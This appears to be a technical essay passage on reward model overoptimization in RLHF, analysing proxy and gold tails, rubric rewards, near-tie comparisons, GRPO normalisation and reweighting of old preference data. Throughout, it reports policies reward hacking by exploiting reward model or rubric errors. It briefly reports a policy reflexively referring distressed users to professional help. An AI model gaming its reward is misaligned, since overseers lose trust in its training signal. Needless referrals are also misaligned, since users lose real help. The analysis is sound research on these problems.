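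To prevent overoptimization, a reward model must be accurate on the responses it scores highest (the proxy tail), because these include the ones that exploit its errors. To distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones, it must be accurate on the responses that are actually best (the gold tail). Developers can find the proxy tail by scoring responses with the reward model, but to find the gold tail they need people or a stronger model to judge quality.

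A less flexible reward model does badly with either tail. If it can learn only c, the points per step from A to D, fitting it to the proxy tail gives c = −3, the same value as fitting it to the best-of-64 winners. Training from π with this reward model lowers the average gold reward from 1.00 to 0.17. Fitting it to the gold tail gives c = −1, which exactly undoes the previous round of training by returning the policy to μ, and the average falls to 0.66. Both fits favour the vague answer A, which neither tail contains.

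Some exploits may appear in neither tail of the old data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward models on two handwritten answers about US presidential elections. The reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors to one that admitted to not knowing. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained only model-written responses, which were probably unlike the fluent answer.

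### Rubrics built from strong responses

Zhang and colleagues collected responses from stronger models to get examples from the gold tail. They used these responses to write rubrics, rather than fitting a reward model to comparisons of the responses. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, each with an importance from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

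GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then sees two strong responses and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. In the repeated version, GPT-4.1 revises the rubric each time using the two responses from a pool that score highest under the current rubric. One medical prompt describes a patient with an infected blood clot behind the eye. Two responses each scored 18 out of 20 before GPT-4.1 revised the rubric. Its additions included a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

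Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics based on "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a diverse pool from 16 leading models of the time. They used each type of rubric to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model without chat training. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 rated the trained policy's responses above those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. To measure a rubric's accuracy, they checked how often it agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (the high-reward region) and on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base (the low-reward region).

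| Rubric | High-reward accuracy | Low-reward accuracy | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria that experts selected, so its scores are a check on GPT-4.1's preferences. The win rate also rose from 37.2% with the prompt-only rubric to 49.6% with the rubric from diverse pairs in finance, and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. In longer runs, policies trained with the simplest rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with rubrics from diverse pairs declined much later.

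The fairest test of the tail argument compares one good pair with one great pair, since both involve a single revision. Great pairs gave a higher win rate in all three domains, by three to four points in most tests. They also improved accuracy more in the high-reward region and less in the low-reward region, as expected under the tail argument. Going from one pair to four adds both revisions and strong responses, and their effects can't be separated without a test of four good pairs, which was not run.

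Diverse pairs gave the policy with the highest win rate, even though their rubric was 1.3 points less accurate in the high-reward region than the rubric from four ordinary great pairs. With 1,000 prompts, that difference could be due to chance. The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so 49.2% doesn't mean that the rubric performed at chance. Longer rubrics produce fewer ties, which could account for some of the improvement.

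#### Why not train on the strong responses directly?

Zhang and colleagues tried this too, using Bradley–Terry reward models with GPT-4.1's preferences as labels. A reward model trained on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base produced a policy with a 26.8% win rate in health. One trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a policy with a 22.4% win rate and a lower HealthBench score. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, at about 0.303.

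They infer that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing that impress a judge without making the answers more useful. Rubrics should avoid this problem, because a criterion such as mentioning urgent imaging applies to a response regardless of its source.

This side experiment is closer to a test of the tail target for an ordinary reward model than the rubric results are, and comparisons between excellent responses alone gave the worse policy. But the two sets differ in authorship as well as quality. Reweighting would remove the difference in style by selecting the best of μ's own responses, although an old dataset may contain few excellent ones. Zhang and colleagues also used only about 5,000 comparisons of each kind, and they note that others have used up to 20 million samples to train good reward models on responses from other models.

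Policies can exploit rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models recheck the grading. Among the criteria that a weak training grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

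Overall quality declined even with the strong grader. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges without them preferred the model from before training. The policy had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because many criteria reward a response for containing something and few penalise errors. Zhang and colleagues judged their policies without rubrics and still found improvements, so rubric training doesn't always lead to this decline. But a rubric written to separate excellent responses can miss faults that none of those responses had.

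### Errors outside the tail

The exponential formula describes a policy that has reached the optimum of KL-penalised training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how the policy changes on the way to an optimum. They analyse a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the responses share no features, the policy gradient changes the logit of response y, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

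π(y)·(r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average proxy reward. They identify two kinds of error that are usually benign:

- **A wrong score below the initial average.** The response loses probability whether its score is slightly or far too low. This is harmful if the response is actually the best one.
- **A wrong score on a response that the initial policy rarely writes.** The factor π(y) keeps its influence small.

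Whether errors on rare responses are benign depends on how long training lasts. This reconciles their benign status with the tail argument, which applies because exploits and excellent responses are often rare under μ. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors change the policy little up to a time T, but the maximum probability their proof allows for these responses shrinks as e^(−10B²T), where B is the largest length of a response's feature vector. With B = 1, each unit of training time makes the requirement about 22,000 times stricter. In the bread example, D has a probability of only 0.02 under μ, but two rounds of training raise it to 0.30, so overrating it does little harm at first and a lot later.

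Their main result is that mediocre responses can stall training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and many bad ones with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and that of the best response at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, so the best response loses probability at first. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls.

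Giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 would avoid the trap, so an error in the proxy can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer. The effect also appeared in a language model trained to meet two formatting constraints. When each constraint earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the one that was easier at the start, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

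These results partly support a tail-only target and partly count against it. Such a target gives no weight to mediocre responses, and underrating those can be harmless or even useful. But a common, bad response with a middling proxy reward can trap the policy just as a mediocre one does. A tail-only target excludes the comparisons that would expose this error, because they involve responses outside the tail. The reward model's scores for ordinary responses then depend on how it happens to generalise.

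Shang and colleagues also tested which errors matter in practice. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, then compared how well different measures of reward model accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward. Predictions usually improved when the accuracy measure excluded mistakes where every rejected response scored below the policy's average. This supports paying less attention to the bottom of the proxy ranking, but not to everything below the top tenth. The correlations between accuracy and gain still stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

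### How reliable are high scores?

Correcting a reward model at high scores is most useful if the model is least accurate there, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that very high and very low scores were the most reliable. They generated ten responses to each of 164 programming problems, grouped the responses by score and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share varied little at very high and very low scores and much more in between. They found the same pattern on two other programming datasets and two sets of mathematics problems.

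The reward model may still be unable to rank the top responses. Suppose that in every repetition, 95% of the programs that score above 0.8 are correct. A score above 0.8 is then a reliable sign of a correct program, but a program that scores 0.95 may be no more likely to be correct than one that scores 0.85. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also grouped responses with similar scores and used the group averages to measure R², the share of the variation in correctness that a straight-line fit to the rewards explains. It was 0.89 for all responses, 0.95 for a mix of the best and worst by proxy reward, and only 0.45 for the best alone. Part of that drop comes from the narrower range of scores, which leaves less variation to explain.

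They then used these selections to train policies with PPO. Without filtering, the policy solved 80.2% of problems in a standard programming test and 29.8% in a set of harder contest problems. Training only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt lowered these results to 75.8% and 16.8%, while training on a mix of the best and worst gave 82.4% and 30.4%. From this, they suggest that reinforcement learning needs bad examples for contrast. A reward model also learns from differences between responses, so the result is a warning about targets that cover only the high-reward tail, although the experiment filtered the policy's training data, not the reward model's.

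Bai and colleagues found a related weakness in 2022. When they tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and their scores are close together. Weighting the tail more heavily can help only with the shortage of data, and only by making the few available comparisons count more.

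Bai and colleagues collected new labels instead. They trained the best policy they could, asked people to compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy, and repeated the process. Because training narrows the range of responses a policy produces, they collected labels on several versions of the policy at once. Even with labels on high-reward responses, their final reward model was still least accurate there, with 67% accuracy on comparisons from the trained policies, 70% on those selected by best-of-n and 74% on those from the early models.

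Bai and colleagues' data on harmful requests lacked the gold tail. People chose the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies. As a result, some policies earned very high proxy rewards with exaggerated responses, such as recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any distress. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful, but it had little chance to learn this from their comparisons.

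To test the value of the new labels, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the early models and another on the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n selections and trained policies. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. But the trained policies' responses were both higher-scoring and closer to what the next policy would write, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from covering the tail and how much from keeping the data up to date.

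## Correcting the mix of comparisons rather than the mix of responses

Weighting for the current policy, a forecast policy, best-of-n winners or the high-reward tail changes how much each response counts. A target defined on pairs would instead let engineers choose which differences between responses the reward model should get right. They might favour near-ties, pairs with almost equal gold rewards, because a trained policy can produce many of them and the old data contain few near-ties between responses like the policy's.

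### Which errors reach the policy

Recall that the policy gradient can be written over pairs as

½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)),

where y and y′ are independent responses from π. Multiplying out the brackets gives half of two ordinary gradients, because the terms that combine one response's reward with the other's ∇log π average to zero.

Now let e(y) = r(y) − r\*(y) be the reward model's error on y. Subtracting the same formula for the gold reward gives the error in the gradient:

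½ · average of (e(y) − e(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

If the reward model overrates both responses by 2 points, the pair adds no error. If it instead overrates the worse response by 0.7 points and scores the better one correctly, the effect depends on the true gap. When the true gap is 2, the proxy gap is 1.3, and training still favours the better response. In a near-tie with a true gap of 0.2, the proxy gap is −0.5, and training favours the worse one. The gradient error is the same size in both cases.

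Reversing a near-tie does little direct damage, however. A small step of KL-penalised training changes π to a policy proportional to π·exp(s·r), with s close to zero. The average gold reward then changes, per unit of s, by

½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′)) · (r\*(y) − r\*(y′)).

Each pair contributes its proxy gap times its gold gap, so if two reversed pairs have the same proxy gap, one with a gold gap of 0.2 does a tenth as much damage as one with a gold gap of 2.

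In the bread example, this rate is +0.30 for the current policy. The proxy wrongly puts C above B, although people prefer B by 1 point, and this lowers the rate by 0.05. It also puts D above B, although people prefer B by 4 points. This second error lowers the rate by 0.16, even though the policy produces the B–D pair less than half as often as the B–C pair. If a later policy writes only B and C, equally often, the rate is −0.25. Only the B–C pair contributes to it, so the reward model's accuracy on every other pair makes no difference.

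### Why old comparisons contain few useful near-ties

With unlimited data, the product weights π(y₁)·π(y₂)/(μ(y₁)·μ(y₂)) reproduce the policy's mix of pairs exactly, including how close the two responses in each pair are, but in a finite dataset they can only increase the influence of pairs already there.

Suppose the gold rewards of μ's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the trained policy's responses with mean 2 and standard deviation ½. Two responses from μ differ in gold reward by more than 1 point 48% of the time, compared with 16% for two from the trained policy. In nearly half of the trained policy's pairs, both responses have a gold reward between 1.5 and 2.5. Among 100,000 comparisons from μ, only about 370 have both responses in that range, and in only about 160 of those do the rewards differ by less than 0.2.

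Reweighting the data to match how often each response appears doesn't add comparisons that the data lacks. If every old comparison pairs a strong response with a weak one, the data will contain no comparison between two strong responses, no matter how much total weight engineers give the strong ones.

The normal example assumes that training narrows the range of quality, which it doesn't always do. But Bai and colleagues did find that training made responses less diverse, and *Llama 2* reports that annotators chose "negligibly better" or "unsure" more often as the models improved.

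Engineers who want to favour near-ties also have to find them without knowing the gold reward, and the proxy gap is a poor guide when the proxy is wrong. In the bread example, the proxy gap is smallest for A–B, B–C and C–D, but the gold gaps for these pairs are 3, 1 and 3. A and D also have a gold gap of 1, although the proxy puts them furthest apart.

### How many votes a near-tie needs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses differ by 0.2 in gold reward, 55% of people prefer the better one. A majority vote would need about 270 people to identify it with 95% reliability. With a gap of 1, 73% prefer the better response and the vote would need 11 people, while with a gap of 2, 88% prefer it and the vote would need 3.

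The 160 close comparisons in the normal example have an average gap of about 0.1. If each has one vote, we would expect about 84 votes for the better response and 76 for the worse one. Even if all 160 pairs differed in the same feature, so that the reward model could pool the votes, the majority would favor the better response only about three times in four. Weighting each comparison by 100 would not change this, because it adds no votes.

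Votes on near-ties are still useful. Their order is unreliable because the gap is small enough for a modest error to reverse it, but a vote on a near-tie gives a more precise estimate of the gap's size than a vote on a wide pair. The variance of an estimate from n votes is roughly 1/(n·p·(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the better response. One vote therefore gives a standard error of about 2.0 points when the gap is 0.2, 3.1 when it is 2 and 4.7 when it is 3, although these values are only meaningful when averaged over many votes. Votes on very wide pairs are almost unanimous, so they do little to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5. The gradient error depends on the size of the mistakes, so votes on near-ties can help reduce it even when no individual order is certain.

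#### Experiments without label noise

In their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues removed this noise by always labelling the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so a single label identifies the better response however small the gap. If they had drawn labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead, 45% of the labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2 would have been wrong. These labels therefore make it much easier for a correction that puts more weight on close pairs to work than human labels would.

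Noise-free labels also remove information about the size of the gap. Voters may split 55 to 45 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another, but the gold model's labels record only which response is better. If the reward model can order every pair correctly, it can always lower its loss by widening all the gaps, including those that should be small. The policy gradient depends on the sizes of the gaps, so noise-free labels can still produce a misleading reward model.

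The run with GPT-4.1 nano as the annotator is closer to human labelling, because it used the judge's choices rather than a fixed score. The judge had to pick one summary even if neither was good, and Ackermann and colleagues noticed that it slightly favoured whichever came first. When evaluating policies, they presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. The correction helped in this run too, so it may not depend on perfect labels, but they didn't report results by how close each pair was.

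### Separating new responses without labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed *MetaRM*, an early method meant to make the reward model distinguish between the policy's current responses without collecting labels on them. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at successive points in reinforcement learning. The variance of the proxy gap shrank as training continued, and they concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish responses. But the responses may also have become more alike, in which case a reliable reward model should give them more similar scores.

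Their method measures separation by averaging σ(|r(y) − r(y′)|) over pairs of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the separation on a batch of unlabelled responses from the current policy.
2. Temporarily move the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases the separation.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on old human comparisons, using the temporary parameters.
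4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters.

Dou and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns more from old comparisons that also help to separate the new responses, which would be an implicit form of reweighting. But for a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the steps above have the opposite effect. If the temporary move puts a comparison's winner further ahead, the loss on that comparison becomes flatter, so it contributes a smaller update. Neural reward models are more complicated, so the explanation could still be right, but the algebra alone doesn't establish it.

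#### Wider gaps can be wrong

The separation measure uses an absolute value, so it ignores which response is better. Increasing the measure widens each gap in its existing direction. It also has the strongest effect on pairs with nearly equal scores, whose order is usually the least certain. In the bread example, the temporary step would move C further above B and D further above C, and both orders are wrong. Only the old human comparisons could correct this, and they contain few such pairs.

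Dou and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, repeating reward-model and policy training for several rounds. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with the supervised fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per task.

| Round | Harmlessness: wins | Helpfulness: wins | Summaries: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
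| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 72% |

Against a policy trained with ordinary PPO, the best round won 65% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 5%. It won 62% of summary comparisons and lost 31%. The rest were ties. But Dou and colleagues didn't compare it with repeated training using a reward model refitted in the ordinary way, so some of the gain could come from the extra rounds of training or from choosing the best round.

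The reward model separated the new responses more widely, and its accuracy on the original comparisons stayed about the same. Dou and colleagues didn't report its accuracy on the new responses, so we can't tell whether the wider gaps favored the better responses. In the last round, the win rate fell by 5 or 6 points on all three tasks. For any one task, a fall of that size on 100 prompts could be chance, but human judges also gave lower win rates in the last round on all three. On the dialogue tasks, the proxy reward was still rising at that point.

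### Small gaps can slow training or distort it

A reward model does need to separate the policy's responses to some extent. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's responses to one prompt. They use the identity

reward variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

A reward model that ranks all responses correctly but gives them almost the same score has a low reward variance, which makes the policy gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly enough to make up for the slow start. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold.

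They also prove that, for a policy with a separate parameter for each response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above the rest. But a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

#### What happens when the training pairs change

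Razin and colleagues came close to testing the mix of comparisons directly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of pair. Some pairs were two responses from the initial policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled both kinds. All scores in the table are on a common scale.

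| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

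The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ordered 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of the policy's own pairs. Training on policy pairs for half of the prompts raised accuracy on policy pairs by 5.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback pairs by only 0.4. Going from half of the prompts to all of them raised accuracy on policy pairs by only another 2 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback pairs by nearly 13. A mixture looks better than either extreme here, although the two kinds of pair differ in who wrote the responses as well as in how close the two responses are in quality.

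Every trained reward model had a higher variance than the gold reward. On the policy's responses, the scores from the model trained only on policy pairs had a standard deviation about 1.6 times that of the gold reward. That model still ordered a third of the pairs incorrectly, so some of the spread in its scores must have been error.

Policies trained on the version of the gold reward with smaller gaps improved in gold reward much more slowly than policies trained on the less accurate models. In the first few epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

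In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, gave the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But because it was inaccurate, it did not produce larger gains in gold reward. Razin and colleagues therefore recommend judging reward models by both accuracy and variance for the policy that developers intend to train.

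#### Normalising each group of responses

Some algorithms make small proxy gaps much more influential. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and computes

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. If four responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 2.40, 2.41, 2.42 and 2.43 give the same advantages. A difference of 0.01 in reward therefore moves the policy as much as a difference of 1, even if the smaller difference comes entirely from errors in the reward model.

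In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage and identify it as a cause of overoptimization in image generation. When they trained an image generator with one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the colours became oversaturated. They argue that clipping the advantages would reduce the size of the updates but not the tendency to follow the reward model's bias.

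Their remedy uses a model that picks the better of two images. The model compares every pair in the group, and each image's reward is the share of the others it beats. They argue that judging which of two similar images is better is easier than scoring each one precisely. They report an overall gain of 5.84% on their own benchmark, with larger gains in text rendering and logical reasoning.

Win rates don't remove the amplification. If the comparison model ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. The benefit must come from ranking close images more accurately, or from preventing one extreme score from dominating a group. The experiments used images, so the benefit may differ in size for text.

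Given the different algorithms, these results are consistent with those of Razin and colleagues. Their main experiments used RLOO, which compares a response's reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Small gaps in proxy reward therefore produce small updates, and training is slow. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which scales those updates up to full size, so training is faster but more sensitive to errors. If developers use GRPO, the pair target should give extra weight to prompts whose responses receive similar scores, because GRPO divides the errors on those prompts by a smaller standard deviation.

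### Choosing differences that affect the policy

A close comparison is useful only if its result could change what the policy does next. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with two simple examples. The paper studies methods that collect new comparisons during training and favour responses whose reward might be high but is still uncertain.

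In the first example, one answer has a gold reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An existing method, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy. It measures uncertainty relative to a reference distribution that gives most of its weight to the best answer. The two bad answers have uncertain rewards relative to the best one, so the policy favours them and VPO keeps comparing them with each other. These comparisons give no information about how either bad answer compares with the best one.

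Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this method stays far from the best policy for about ½·exp(R/β) rounds, where R is the largest reward the model allows. For R/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. The comparisons between the two bad answers are all near-ties, but the policy needs to learn about a wider gap.

The second example tests the obvious alternative of comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the original policy. Suppose the original policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, and two much better answers have rewards that differ by 2. Either of them will almost certainly beat the terrible answer, so the votes don't show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that this method can also go a very long time without improving.

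They instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. As the policy improves, both answers improve, and the comparison helps show whether the latest change was good. They prove that the total loss from using imperfect policies over T rounds grows as T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), with no exponential dependence on R/β. The proof covers a finite set of separate answers, so votes on one answer don't help the model judge others. The method also requires new labels, as PILAF does, although PILAF favours pairs with wide proxy gaps.

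#### The same idea as weights

Li and Yan don't reweight old data, but their rule does define a target over pairs. In the first round, the previous policy is μ, and the weight for an old comparison is

w(y₁, y₂) = ½ · [π(y₁)/μ(y₁) + π(y₂)/μ(y₂)].

This weight is the average of the two ratios, whereas the usual correction uses their product. In the bread example, C against D gets a weight of 3.75 instead of 12.5. If the policy makes each of two responses 130 times as likely as μ does, their comparison gets a weight of 130 instead of about 17,000. The average also keeps comparisons between the new policy's typical responses and ordinary responses from μ, which show whether the reward model overrates the new responses as a group.

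The weights are smaller because μ stays on one side of each pair. In later rounds, the previous policy is no longer μ, so the formula contains products again. Engineers can avoid this by keeping μ on one side, but that is the design in Li and Yan's second example, which fails when μ's responses are too poor to distinguish among better ones.

### The case for clearly different pairs

*Llama 2* (2023) takes the opposite view of near-ties, arguing that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. Meta's annotators chose the better response and rated how much better it was. Meta measured the accuracy of its two reward models separately for each rating. The figures below show how often the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model on safety comparisons.

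| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models were barely better than guessing on the closest pairs. But even a perfect reward model would agree with a single annotator only 55% of the time on pairs with a gold gap of 0.2. An accuracy of 54.7% could mean that the model has learned almost nothing about these pairs, or that it is nearly as accurate as possible when measured against single votes. Meta also found that annotators agreed with one another less on similar responses, as we would expect if much of the error came from the labels.

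Close pairs were common in Meta's data. At most about a third of the helpfulness comparisons were rated "significantly better". Accuracy was 80.7% on those comparisons and at least 54.7% on every other rating, so a larger share would have raised overall accuracy above the actual 63.2%. Meta collected these comparisons from its latest models, so they should contain more near-ties between good responses than an old dataset does.

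Meta used the ratings to train the reward model as well. It changed the loss to

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m),

where the margin m is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference. With m = 1, for example, a winner that scores 1 point higher still adds 0.69 to the loss, the same as a tie would in the ordinary loss. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on clearly different pairs.

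Reweighting by these ratings would not be an ordinary importance correction, because the ratings reflect the annotators' opinions and the preference probability would no longer cancel. Suppose 73% of all annotators prefer one response, but 95% of those who call the difference significant prefer it. Keeping only the labels from the second group would make a reward gap of 1 look like 3.

The accuracy figures don't test Meta's claim that clear differences matter most, because they measure the reward models and not the policies trained with them. The claim is still plausible given how Meta trained its models. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate best-of-n winners. Choosing the worse of two near-tied responses then barely affects the policy, but choosing a much worse response can do substantial harm.

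### When near-ties matter

Early in training, or when a policy still produces responses of very different quality, the correction should prioritize pairs with a clear difference in quality. These pairs account for most of the possible gain in gold reward, and a few votes are enough to identify the better response. Near-ties matter more later, when the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes and most pairs of its responses are close in quality. They also matter more under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny scoring error into a large update.

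How quality changes between the responses determines whether wide comparisons can replace close ones. Suppose every extra heading makes an answer 0.1 points worse. Two answers that differ by 2 headings are nearly tied, and settling their order reliably would take 270 votes. Two answers that differ by 20 headings are 2 points apart, so 3 votes would be enough. A reward model that learns a constant penalty per heading from the wide comparison can use it to order the close pair.

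Now suppose the first three headings each add 0.5 points and every later one subtracts 0.1. An answer with eight headings beats one with none by 1 point, so 73% of people prefer it, but it is 0.2 points worse than an otherwise identical answer with six. If the reward model can learn only a constant effect per heading, it will learn from comparisons between none and eight that more headings are better. A policy that already writes six to eight headings will then add more. Each addition will make its answers only 0.1 points worse, but 20 of them will make the answers 2 points worse.

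Comparing responses with six and eight headings would reveal the mistake, and a correction for close pairs could help most here. It would need either enough old comparisons of this kind to make the votes reliable or new labels on the policy's own responses. Comparing six headings with twelve, a gap of 0.6, would take about 30 votes instead of 270 and stay within the range where extra headings do harm. The most useful pairs may therefore be moderately far apart but still close enough to show which way the policy should move.

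## Whether existing labels can reach the chosen target

Reweighting changes how much each old comparison counts, so a target is useful only if enough of them resemble comparisons drawn from it. For some targets, a dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons is worth only a few hundred drawn from the target itself, and for a policy that has moved far from μ, it may be worth less than one.

### Counting the usable comparisons

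The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. For N examples with weights w₁ to w_N, it is

(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

A hundred comparisons with equal weights count as 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, they count as about 4, because one person's answer makes up about half of the total weight.

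Importance weights average 1 under μ, so in a large dataset the usable share of the comparisons is 1 divided by the average of w². *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves an error bound for weighted fitting that also depends on the squared weights. If a comparison's weight is unrelated to how informative it is, N weighted comparisons count in the bound like N/(average of w²) unweighted ones.

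The usable share is easy to calculate if a response's weight depends only on its position u in the proxy ranking. For best-of-n winners, the weight is n·u^(n−1), so

average of w² = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n−1).

The usable share of single responses is therefore (2n−1)/n². A pair's weight is the product of two independent weights, so the usable share of pairs is ((2n−1)/n²)².

For KL-penalised training on rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a response with reward u has weight proportional to e^(u/β). When β is small, the usable share is about 2β for responses and 4β² for pairs. A second round of training with the same β is equivalent to halving β, which cuts the usable share of pairs to a quarter.

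The table applies these formulas to a dataset of 278,496 pairs, the number that Ackermann and colleagues used for OCRM.

| Target | Usable share of responses | Usable share of pairs | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised training, β = 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 11,100 |
| The same after one more round | 10% | 1% | 2,800 |
| Top tenth by proxy reward | 10% | 1% | 2,800 |
| Best of 4 | 44% | 19% | 53,300 |
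| Best of 16 | 12% | 1.5% | 4,100 |
| Best of 64 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 270 |
| One best-of-64 winner, one response from μ | – | 6% | 16,800 |

The last row uses a target over pairs in which only one response has to be a winner, so each pair's weight is the average of its two responses' weights. The dataset is about 60 times as useful for this target as for pairs of winners, but mainly for comparing winners with ordinary responses.

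These figures are more favorable than the worst-case bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove. In the bread example, 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 36,000 for the current policy, compared with 640 under the bound, and 2,600 for the further-trained policy, compared with 30. For best-of-64, it is 140.

### Why real responses do worse

Weights based on rank change only when the reward changes. The probability of a real response also depends on its wording, and training changes the wording in many ways that don't affect the reward. A policy might start to use "for example" more often than "for instance", and weights based on probability would then change for every response containing either phrase.

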